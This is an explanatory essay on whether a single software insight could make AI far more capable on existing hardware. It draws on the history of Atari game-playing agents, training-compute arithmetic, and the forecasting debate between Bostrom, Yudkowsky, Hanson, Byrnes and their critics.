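# Can better software alone make an AI system far more capable on the same hardware? The evidence from game-playing AI

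## What counts as a gain from software alone

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that acquire their abilities through training. During training, a computer runs the program on many examples or attempts and adjusts it slightly as it goes. The system's capability depends on the chips, the amount of data, and the software, meaning the methods by which it learns and computes. New chips cost money and take years to design and build, but a better method can run on existing machines. Some forecasters therefore argue that a single advance in method could make AI systems far more capable without new chips. Programs that learn to play Atari video games are part of the evidence for this argument, because later ones learn faster, or from less play, than earlier ones. Whether each result bears on the argument depends on what the later program used less of.

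### Learning to play Atari

The Atari programs use reinforcement learning. The program, called the agent, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward for a good action may arrive thousands of actions later.

The Atari 2600 was a home games console. Its games suit this kind of research because they differ considerably but share one screen format and always produce a score. Researchers run them on an emulator at 60 screen images, or frames, per second. An agent usually makes one decision every four frames, and the emulator repeats its last action in between. Each decision is called a step, so 100,000 steps are 400,000 frames. Researchers count in both units, and confusing them causes a fourfold error.

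The usual baseline for later agents is DeepMind's DQN (Deep Q-Network), introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). Earlier programs relied on hand-designed visual features, but DQN learned its joystick actions from raw pixels, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes as a major achievement. The network receives the last four frames, shrunk and converted to greyscale, and produces a number for each possible action. This number, the Q-value, estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring.

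Training relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings at once plus the value of the best action available next, with later rewards counting a little less:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward, s′ and a′ the next situation and action, and γ the discount on future rewards. If the game involves chance, the right-hand side is an average. At first the two sides differ widely, and each update adjusts the network to narrow the gap. DQN stores the most recent million frames and draws 32 past steps at random for each update, a technique called experience replay. DQN can therefore use each step in many updates, and the random draw breaks up runs of nearly identical frames, which can make learning unstable.

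Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on seven games for ten million frames each. It beat an expert human player on three and fell far short on three others, which demand longer plans. To compare such results across games, researchers use the human-normalized score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0% and the human tester 100%. In Breakout, DQN averaged 168 points against 31 for the human and 1.2 for random play, which is about 560%. In Seaquest it scored 1,705 against 28,010 for the human and 110 for random play, or about 6%. Over all seven games the mean is roughly 143% and the median roughly 53%, so the same agent is well above human level by the mean but well below it by the median. The human baseline is also modest. Mnih and colleagues' expert had about two hours on each game, and Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in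 Atari*, argues that the standard human scores are far from those of the best players.

The longer DQN runs that later work usually cites took 200 million frames, or about 1,000 hours of human play, according to the blog post *From "Bigger, Better, Faster" to "Smaller, Sparser, Stranger"*. People pick up these games in minutes. That contrast led Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, to test agents on only 100,000 steps, just under two hours of play, in each of 26 games. This test, now known as Atari 100k, measures sample efficiency, or how little play an agent needs to reach a given score. It includes only games on which existing methods could already make progress, so it leaves out some of the hardest.

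### What goes into training time

Suppose an agent needs N steps of play to reach a certain score, and the computer performs c arithmetic operations for each of those steps. The figure c has to include everything: choosing the action, replaying old steps, updating the network. The total compute is then N × c. If the chips can together perform at most H operations per second, and the program keeps a share u of that capacity busy, the training time is

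T = N × c / (H × u)

*DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training large models across many machines, uses this relation for language models. It also follows from the two methods in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. One method multiplies the operations in each pass through the network by the number of passes. The other multiplies training time, the number of chips, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed in use. Both give the total number of operations used in training, so setting them equal gives the formula.

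The share u stays well below 1 in practice, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at 30 to 50% for large training runs, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for the language model Llama 3.1. Software can change N, c and u, but changing H requires new or additional chips.

A small invented example shows how far these quantities can come apart. All four rows describe training to the same score.

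| | Steps of play (N) | Operations per step (c) | Total compute (N × c) | Peak operations per second (H) | Share in use (u) | Time (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 10 million | 1 billion | 10 quadrillion | 10 trillion | 20% | 83 minutes |
| New agent | 1 million | 20 billion | 20 quadrillion | 10 trillion | 20% | 167 minutes |
| New agent, faster code | 1 million | 20 billion | 20 quadrillion | 10 trillion | 50% | 67 minutes |
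| New agent, four chips | 1 million | 20 billion | 20 quadrillion | 40 trillion | 20% | 42 minutes |

The new agent needs a tenth as much play as the old one but twice as much compute, so it gets less out of each operation. With faster code or more chips it also finishes sooner, and someone who looked only at play and time would see a large improvement in both. The new agent may well be useful where practice time is expensive, as it is for a robot.

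This happens with real agents too. Kaiser and colleagues' agent, SimPLe, learns to predict the next screen of a game and then practises inside its predictions. It used about 100,000 steps (two hours) of real play and 15.2 million simulated steps. Simulating one frame took about 32 milliseconds on the graphics chip they used, against 0.4 milliseconds for a step of the real emulator. At 32 milliseconds each, the simulated frames alone would occupy a single chip for more than five days.

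Gains from software can be measured more cleanly in image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much compute various networks need to match AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Wide ResNet-50 matched it after 7 passes over the training images, compared with AlexNet's 90, but needed about 15 times as many operations per image, so it used some 16% more compute overall. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass, so it used 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

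### Putting a number on the gain

The factor of 44 is a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named this measure and described how to estimate it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They applied it to techniques that developers add after the main training, but the steps work for any method. Researchers train a system the old way on a budget C, then apply the new method on the same budget and record the better score. They then estimate the budget C′ at which the old way would have reached that score. The gain is C′ / C, so if the old way would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

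A figure like this applies only to one test and one family of systems, so a technique has no single gain. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain above 3,900 on following instructions, above 130 on some other language tests, and none on many more.

The figure can also depend on where along the scale one measures. Hernandez and Brown measure how much less compute it now takes to reach an old score. Davidson and colleagues hold compute fixed and ask how much the old method would have needed to reach the new score. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* represents each method as a line on a graph, with compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, so better software shifts the line to the left. If the old and new lines are parallel, both ways of measuring give the same answer. The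 post stresses that parallel lines are an assumption. Some changes, known as scale-dependent improvements, reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in larger runs.

### Cheaper is not the same as more capable

In the formula for training time, N is the number of steps needed to reach a score chosen beforehand. The formula therefore measures how long a system takes to reach that score, not how far it could go beyond it. To show that software alone can make a system far more capable, a study would have to report a much higher score on the same hardware with the same training time.

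An agent that reaches the old score on a tenth of the compute may not reach a higher score with the full amount, because learning curves flatten, and a method that improves quickly can flatten early. At 100,000 steps, SimPLe was well ahead of PPO, a standard model-free reinforcement learning method, meaning one that learns no model of the game. By 500,000 steps the two were level, and Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that SimPLe's final scores were on the whole lower than those of the best model-free methods. Their curves plot score against the amount of play rather than compute, but a curve plotted against compute can flatten in the same way. Some games also have a maximum score. In Pong it is 21, which DQN reached in its best game, so later agents can only reach it sooner.

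The reverse also occurs. VGG-11, another of the image networks that Hernandez and Brown tested, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute at every level of accuracy that AlexNet could reach. Measured by the compute needed to match the old score, it is a step backwards. Hernandez and Brown suspect that measurements like theirs miss the largest software gains for a related reason, which is that a new ability has no earlier compute figure to compare with. They guess that scaling up DQN until it matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more, but nobody ran that experiment. If the old method levels off below the new score, no budget C′ exists and the gain has no finite value.

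### Insights, tuning, code and machines

A real gain may not come from a software insight, meaning a new idea about how a system learns or computes. Many gains that look like insights come from tuning, the search for better settings of a known method. In its first comparisons, SimPLe beat Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, on almost all the games. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow carefully, but for runs of a million steps. When other researchers retuned it for short runs, each system did better on 13 games. Hernandez and Brown saw a similar effect when they smoothed the schedule by which a network's adjustments shrink during training. The change often raised the efficiency they measured two to four times, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy.

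Better code mostly raises u, so the agent learns the same things in less time. Since u cannot exceed 1, this gain is limited. A program that already uses 40% of its chips' capacity can speed up by a factor of 2.5 at most. Hernandez and Brown do not count such speedups. Adding machines raises H and shortens training but does not change the total compute.

There is no sharp line between insights and other software gains. DQN's experience replay came from work on robots published in 1993. BBF, a 2023 Atari agent, combined several recent techniques. Its designers found the combination by experiment rather than from theory, according to *From "Bigger, Better, Faster" to "Smaller, Sparser, Stranger"*. DQN and BBF are both software gains, but it would be a stretch to trace either to one new idea.

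Three questions sort the game results.

1. **Was the hardware the same?** Training time cannot settle this, since it depends on the precise machines and code. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) calls comparisons of it between papers "dubious at best".
2. **Was the total compute the same?** Less play does not show it and neither does a shorter run, as the invented agents above make plain. It takes a count of operations, and even that count misses time lost to memory and communication.
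3. **Did the system do something new?** That means a score, or a game, that the old method did not reach on the same budget.

An agent that matches an old score sooner, on the same chips and with fewer operations, passes the first test and exceeds what the second requires. It can still fail the third, which is the one the forecasters' argument depends on.

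## The argument that one insight could be enough

The forecasters' argument has four premises.

1. Chips that already exist could run far more capable AI systems than the ones they run today.
2. The missing ingredient is a software insight, rather than more chips or more data.
3. That idea could arrive suddenly, in one piece or nearly so, instead of through a long series of small improvements.
4. Once somebody has the idea, developers could apply it at once to hardware already in place.

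If all four hold, AI capability could rise sharply within months without new chips. Forecasters use the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which existing hardware could run a far more capable system if the right software were known. An overhang would not necessarily cause a sudden jump, because many small ideas could use it up gradually.

### Bostrom's equation and the missing insight

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in chapter 4 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes the speed of progress as a fraction:

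rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Thorstad (2024) sets out the definitions in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique discussed later in this section. Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If researchers supply 100 units of effort a year and recalcitrance is 50, they gain two units of intelligence a year. If a new idea reduces recalcitrance to 2, the same researchers gain 50 units a year for as long as it stays that low.

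The equation is close to a definition, so Bostrom has to argue separately that recalcitrance will fall. One of his reasons is that a field may have solved most of the problems in building a capable system and still lack one key insight. Progress looks slow because the finished parts do little without it. Once someone finds it, the system may jump from well below human level to well above it. Slow progress is therefore hard to interpret, since it would look the same whether the field was one step from success or a thousand.

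The missing-insight argument is often made alongside a separate claim about self-improvement. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than any human at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". In Bostrom's equation, the system's own work would then add to optimization power, so each improvement would help produce the next. Whether this loop would continue depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. The missing-insight argument requires only one large fall in recalcitrance, which human researchers could bring about without the loop.

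### One deep idea or many small ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one insight could be enough on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky held that intelligence rests on a few deep ideas. He thought a system built on the right ones could gather the detailed knowledge it needs by itself, and a small team that found them first could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson held that capable systems owe most of their ability to accumulated knowledge and many modest improvements. Because many separate groups contribute these, he expected progress to be spread across the economy and no single project to get far ahead of the rest.

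One of Yudkowsky's main examples was human evolution. People achieve vastly more than other apes, although little evolutionary time separates the two, so perhaps a small change in design had enormous effects. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, gives two replies in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do.) Evolution was not selecting for physics or engineering, so its pace is a poor guide to how fast those abilities grow when someone is trying to improve them. People may also owe their success less to better individual brains than to language, which lets a group keep and share what its members discover.

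Language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, provide evidence for both sides. One general method now handles translation, programming and mathematics, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But it does so only after training on trillions of words of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge Hanson had in mind.

### Byrnes's forecast

Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher, defends a modern version of Yudkowsky's position in *Foom & Doom 1*. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in AI capability.) He believes that language models will never be able to found and run a large company unaided, however much developers scale them up. He expects that a different kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's and with a fairly simple core, will be able to. Engineers currently have to adapt AI to each new line of work, and many forecasters expect future AI systems to take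 over that job. Byrnes thinks the job will disappear, because eight billion people share more or less one brain design, and someone steering an unfamiliar robot by remote control gets much better within hours without anybody redesigning their brain.

Byrnes guesses that such an algorithm could train from scratch to human level on something like one consumer gaming chip. He also puts its training compute at a thousandth of what language models were using in 2022. GPT-4, OpenAI's model from that period, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². He expects a run to take perhaps a couple of weeks on a typical setup of ten Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Together these perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second, so by the formula for training time they would need 23 days at full speed and around two months at 40% of it. His figures therefore agree to within a small factor.

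The rest of the forecast follows from this low hardware requirement. The world's chips could run hundreds of millions of these systems at human speed almost as soon as the first one worked. Byrnes estimates that getting from the stage where the approach first looks impressive to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in nearly every field, would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, where the same stretch takes millions of person-years.

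Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on AI systems improving themselves. He expects recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve, to be low throughout, so progress could be fast without more research effort. He grants that AI systems might speed up the final part, but he thinks Yudkowsky gave that possibility too much weight, because a system that could do excellent AI research would already have the general ability that matters.

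The numbers are guesses, as Byrnes acknowledges. The hardware figure rests on his opinions about what computations the brain performs, and *Foom & Doom 1* does not defend it at length. The most detailed criticism is in a comment beneath the post. The commenter argues that someone will have part of the idea before anyone has all of it. The partial version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, but the data centres built for language models could supply much of that. The commenter therefore expects a system that automates large parts of AI research to appear on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers could also combine the partial version with language models, which would smooth the transition further.

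If this is right, the hardware overhang makes a sudden jump less likely. With more spare hardware, a crude version of the idea becomes useful sooner, so perfecting it later is a smaller step.

Byrnes had anticipated part of this. He argues that anyone who expects a smooth rise has to name a bottleneck that lets the new approach do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. The commenter suggests the slow work of making an algorithm efficient. The commenter notes that language models have a simple core too, which a 30-page guide could convey, but getting from that core to today's systems still took years of research.

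The two also disagree about games. Byrnes compares his future system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard work, but getting it from there to far beyond any human takes very little more. The commenter replies that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. By the commenter's rough estimate, ten times more compute raised AlphaZero by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human Go players, so the climb from skilled to strongly superhuman took 30 to 300 times more compute. For future AI systems at the level of the best humans, the commenter expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same climb of about 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times more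 compute, and a gaming chip would not be enough without a further improvement in the algorithm.

### What the brain proves

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, has some 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as a single, largely uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from vision to mathematics. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of what the six layers do, but nobody has turned any of them into a program that does what the cortex does. So there is at least one very powerful learning method that AI researchers have not yet found.

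That point is hard to dispute, and it supports the premise that an idea is missing. But the brain's existence does not show that the idea is simple or that anyone will find it all at once. The commenter on Byrnes's post thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model.

The size of the gap also depends on what one counts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by the research organisation Forethought on how societies should prepare for very rapid AI progress, estimates that language models are about 100,000 times less efficient than people at learning. Counting words gives a similar figure. Someone who hears and reads 27,000 words a day takes in about 200 million over twenty years. The largest Llama 3.1 model trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about 75,000 times as many.

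That ratio compares amounts of data, and the gap in compute is much smaller. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimates that a brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. GPT-4's training took about 70 times as many. The commenter also estimates that a lifetime's worth of operations would cost roughly $200,000 today and $30,000 in five years. If the estimate is anywhere near right, many research groups can already afford to train a system with as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, which is good support for the premise about hardware. The smaller gap in compute also means that a 100,000-fold difference in data does not imply a compute-equivalent gain of 100,000. An algorithm that matched the brain in both data and compute would save far more data than compute, much as SimPLe needed little real play but a lot of simulation.

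Part of the gap in data may come from size. A brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, more than current language models have parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and larger networks learn more from the same text. A 2022 DeepMind study, usually known as the Chinchilla paper, fitted a formula for how a language model's prediction error depends on its number of parameters P and the amount of text D:

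error = E + A / P^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits a fixed compute budget optimally between a larger network and more text, the P term is about 0.82 times the D term. An infinitely large network would remove the P term. The D term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without changing the error, which would happen if the amount of text shrank by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. A comment on *Scaling hypothesis 2*, a post that asks whether people simply have bigger networks, makes the same point in round numbers. It says that size accounts for about a factor of ten, while the gap is a factor of between a thousand and a million.

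### Evolution and upbringing

Counting words leaves out everything a person learned by other means. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, next-generation AI should learn the way people do, but people do not start from nothing when they learn a new skill. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that it is wrong to compare the roughly thirty hours in which a teenager can learn to drive with the entire training of a self-driving car, because the teenager has already spent some two decades seeing, moving and dealing with other people.

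Upbringing probably does not account for the whole difference. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out that people born blind or deaf often have a normal ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If people learned quickly because they see and hear so much, those born blind or deaf should be much less intelligent. Gwern also considers whether children learn quickly because they choose what to look at and ask about. That could in theory explain the entire gap, but what children choose does not look like especially good training material.

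Evolution is harder to account for. The genome is too small to store much of what an adult knows, but it can specify what a baby pays attention to, what it finds rewarding, and which kinds of regularity it learns most easily. To test how much such expectations matter in video games, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, redrew a simple platform game so that ladders, keys and enemies were unrecognizable, but left the underlying problem unchanged. Players needed about two minutes to finish the original and more than twenty to finish the redrawn version. Much of what looks like fast learning in people is therefore knowledge they already have, from their genes or their childhood.

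One could also count the computation evolution used in its own search. In a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the whole evolution of nervous systems involved about 10⁴¹ operations, far more than any conceivable training run would use. Researchers would not have to repeat that search if they could work out what it found. The missing-insight argument assumes they will work this out, but nobody knows how many separate discoveries that would take.

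After these deductions, a sizeable gap probably remains. A language model trained on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes still tends to need far more examples than an educated adult to master something new. The adult's genes and childhood don't explain that difference very well. The factor of 100,000 is best treated as an upper limit on how much a better algorithm could reduce the data needed, and the true figure may be much lower.

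### How unusual would such a jump be?

AI Impacts assesses the argument using the history of technology. The group measures a sudden advance by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. For example, a jump in the best chess program's rating in 2007 equaled a little over five years of earlier progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare, and the group had verified around five at the time of writing. People have invented many simple and valuable things, so simplicity alone does not usually bring such jumps. To be persuaded, AI Impacts would want strong reason to think that intelligence is an unusually simple invention, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

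Byrnes concedes that profitable ideas rarely go undiscovered for long. He lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a redesigned baseball bat that appeared in 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof, if it comes, may be short. These cases make it plausible that a simple idea could go unnoticed, but they are weaker evidence that this could happen in a field where companies have been spending billions of dollars a year looking for one.

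The base rate is a weaker objection to a large saving in compute than it seems. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 follow-up, Byrnes collects three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance has been halving every six to eight months. A thousandfold saving is about ten halvings, so achieving it in a single step would equal five to seven years of recent progress. That is comparable to the chess leap of 2007 and below the ten years at which AI Impacts begins to call such events rare. Byrnes's full forecast is much bolder. His system would do things that a language model could not do with any amount of compute, so neither the compute-equivalent gain nor the equivalent years of progress would be finite.

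AI Impacts argues that the ability to copy a new program onto existing hardware does not create a jump in capability, though it can enlarge one that has already happened. Any program can be copied easily, but this seldom transforms anything because the new program is usually only slightly better than the one it replaces. A better music player, for example, can spread to every computer in the world without changing much. The group agrees that human-level software, had it appeared at the time of writing, would probably have spread quickly to a lot of hardware, but only because it would have been so much better than everything else running there.

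### Is the missing insight evidence or hope?

Thorstad finds three of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible but too modest to support an explosion: quick improvements to the first computer copy of a human brain, larger stocks of training data, and better hardware. He is more critical of the argument that only one insight may be missing. He agrees that one clever idea might be enough, and that a lone programmer in a basement might have it. But he says this only restates the hope behind the theory, and that Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely.

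This seems a fair criticism of Bostrom's chapter. The story of the last missing piece isn't specific to AI and could also be told about fusion power or a cure for cancer. Most of Thorstad's paper, however, argues against a longer process in which machines keep improving themselves over many orders of magnitude. His arguments about diminishing returns are weaker against a single jump, which does not have to be repeated. His demand for evidence still applies. Byrnes partly meets it, since the brain is a real example of a better algorithm, but he cannot show how many steps away that algorithm is.

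Several prominent researchers now believe that something important is missing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, does not expect larger language models to reach human level, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers the field to be back in an "age of research". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has bet that someone will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer, the design behind current language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as a sign that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling. But even if a new idea is needed, it may work only gradually and with a lot of hardware. Sutskever describes an age of research "with big computers",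 and the transformer took five years and much more compute to become ChatGPT.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) addresses people who accept that human-level AI needs a new idea and conclude that it must be far off. Alexander applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted n years can be expected to last about n more. In its usual form, the chance that it lasts another t years is n / (n + t). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that nothing as important replaces it within three more years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that something does. The chance of an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, reaches 25% in about five years.

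Alexander also thinks the hardware would be ready. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. Companies have since built that capacity, so a laboratory willing to bet on a new approach could quickly give it enough compute to train a network the size of a human brain. He agrees with Byrnes up to this point, but not about what happens next. He argues that in the past, new methods let progress continue after old ones had run out, and he expects the next one to start where language models stop and advance at the same rate. Byrnes would answer that a different algorithm has its own relation between compute and performance, so the old rate doesn't predict the new one. Alexander's expectation rests on only about half a dozen milestones since the 1950s, but Byrnes has no past case of the kind of jump he predicts.

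### What the argument predicts for games

Game-playing programs can show whether a single idea has ever made an AI system far more capable on the same hardware, though they cannot settle how the brain works. If one has, there should be a case where a new method reached scores that the old one could not reach on the same chips with the same number of operations. Removing one component of the new method should undo most of the gain. The method should also work on machines built years before anyone thought of it, because a hardware overhang means that those machines were already powerful enough. If Hanson is closer to the truth, the gains should come from many components that each contribute a little, and whoever adds the most compute should get the best results.

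AI Impacts discusses one possible example, the claim that AlphaZero was a sudden advance in playing several games with one system. The group had not investigated the claim, and said it would be stronger evidence if researchers had already been working hard on that particular measure. Atari scores fit this condition well, since research groups have competed over them for more than a decade. In 2017, Yudkowsky cited the Go program AlphaGo Zero as support for his side of the argument with Hanson. The program was simpler than its predecessors and surpassed them without studying any human games.

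Atari comes up mostly in disputes over the brain comparison. Some participants in online discussions have cited EfficientZero, an agent that learns from about two hours of play, as proof that neural networks can already learn as efficiently as people. Others doubt that its methods would work in settings that are much more complicated than Atari or take much more computation to simulate. If an ordinary neural network can match human learning at these games, EfficientZero may be a good precedent for large gains from software, but it is also evidence against Byrnes's idea that present methods lack some essential ingredient that only the brain has.

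## Atari agents that train faster on modest machines

DQN took about eight days on a graphics chip to learn a single Atari game. Later agents have taken a day, a few hours and then about an hour, often on machines a hobbyist could buy. These speedups may not be entirely the kind of gain the forecasters have in mind, because training time, T = N × c / (H × u), also falls when the chips are faster or more numerous (H) or when better code keeps them busier (u). Compute falls only if the agent needs fewer steps of play (N) or fewer operations per step (c).

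Atari emulators usually run on a computer's main processor, or CPU, and neural networks on a graphics chip, or GPU. A CPU has between a few cores and a few dozen, and each core can run a separate program. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work best when they all do the same calculation on different numbers.

### A3C: sixteen players instead of a replay memory

DQN relies on its replay memory, the store of past steps, to keep its updates varied. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an agent that instead gets this variety by playing 16 copies of a game at once on the 16 cores of a CPU. Each copy has its own player, and all the players share one network. The players are in different parts of the game at any moment, so their updates differ. *Learning to Play* compares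 this method's steadying effect on training to that of experience replay.

Each player acts for a few steps, works out how the network should change, and writes the change into the shared network without waiting for the others. The network has two outputs. The "actor" gives a probability for each action, and the "critic" estimates V(s), the reward still to come from situation s. After k steps the player calculates the advantage of its first action:

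A = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k V(s_k) − V(s₀)

The terms before the minus sign are the rewards the player received plus the critic's estimate of the rewards that will follow. V(s₀) is the critic's estimate of that total at the start. If A is positive, the action turned out better than estimated, and training makes it more likely. A reward therefore immediately affects the updates for the k actions before it, whereas in DQN it reaches earlier actions only through a series of updates.

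After one day of training on 16 CPU cores, A3C had a mean human-normalized score of 344% over 57 games and a median of 68%. DQN had a mean of 122% and a median of 48% after eight days on an Nvidia K40 GPU. After four days, A3C reached 497% and 117%. Prioritized DQN, the best DQN variant at the time, had 464% and 128% after eight days. Mnih and colleagues claimed that A3C beat the state of the art in half the time, which is true of the mean but not the median. Their separate speed comparison on five games also favors A3C, because the A3C curves average the best 5 of 50 runs with different settings, while the DQN curves average five runs with one fixed setting.

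The hardware should have favoured DQN, because a K40 can do more arithmetic per second than a 16-core CPU of that period, so A3C is a real software gain over DQN. One cause is a lower c, since DQN normally trains on each step of play eight times and A3C only once, as Stooke and Abbeel (2018) note in *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Another cause may be u, because the early DQN programs may have left much of the GPU idle. Mnih and colleagues did not count operations, so the two effects are hard to separate.

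They did measure what extra cores contribute. With 16 players instead of one, A3C reached a fixed score 12.5 times faster. A simpler method, which learns Q-values as DQN does but without replay, reached it 24 times faster. A speedup above 16 is possible because the more varied experience also reduced the amount of play the method needed, so N fell while H rose.

Methods that used a GPU soon overtook CPU-only training. *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) described a version of A3C that divided the work between CPU and GPU and ran much faster than the CPU version. About six months later, *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reported training in a few hours with parallel players and a GPU.

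### From ten hours to 21 minutes

*Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Adamski, Adamski and colleagues, 2018) reports the most dramatic speedup for A3C. Its version of the agent took 10 hours to train on one 24-core machine and 21 minutes on 64 machines with 12 cores each, and it played equally well after the shorter run.

The calculation is short:

- Time fell from 600 minutes to 21, a factor of about 29.
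- The number of cores rose from 24 to 768, a factor of 32.
- Core-hours, the number of cores multiplied by the hours they ran, rose from 24 × 10 = 240 to 768 × 0.35 = 269.

The fast run therefore used 12% more computer time than the slow one. Moving H to the other side of the formula gives T × H = N × c / u. If the cores are equally fast, the left side rose by 12%, so the agent either needed more operations or kept the cores less busy. Its learning did not become more efficient. Someone with 768 cores and ten hours could finish 32 training runs by giving each one 24 cores, but only 28 by running them one after another on all the cores.

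To get that close to 32, Adamski and colleagues changed how the machines updated the shared network. At first, each machine changed the network as soon as its update was ready, as the players in A3C do. With 64 machines, the network had often changed several times before an update arrived, so the update was meant for an outdated version. In one such run, learning went well for about 50 minutes and then broke down. They then had one machine collect the updates, average them and apply the result, so that each change to the network draws on 64 × 32 = 2,048 steps of play.

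In *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, Schmidt and Schmied (2021) leave this kind of speedup out of their survey of ways to accelerate training. They argue that it saves time by using more hardware, and that training a large model costs as much as before.

### The same algorithms in better code

Stooke and Abbeel showed that much of DQN's eight to ten days of training was not needed for learning. They kept the existing algorithms but changed how the machine ran them. Their system runs many emulators at once, in two groups. While the GPU computes actions for one group, the CPU cores advance the games in the other, so neither the GPU nor the CPU is idle for long. For DQN, they also increased the batch size, the number of stored steps the agent learns from in one update, from 32 to 512. The agent still trained on each step eight times, but in fewer, larger updates, which run more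 efficiently on a GPU.

With one P100 GPU and five CPU cores, DQN trained on 200 million frames in 8.3 hours. Training usually took about ten days, 29 times as long. The faster version's median score over 49 games was 140%, against a published 96% for the standard version. Part of the speedup comes from H, because the P100 is newer and faster than the K40s used in the earlier runs. Most of the rest must come from u, since the algorithm was the same.

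Adding more GPUs helped much less. These are the hours each algorithm needed for 200 million frames:

| Algorithm | 1 GPU | 8 GPUs | GPU-hours with 1 | GPU-hours with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C (A3C with synchronized players) | 3.8 | 0.59 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| PPO | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Categorical DQN | 10.7 | 1.8 | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| DQN | 8.3 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 20.8 |
| Rainbow (slightly simplified) | 14.1 | 6.4 | 14.1 | 51.2 |

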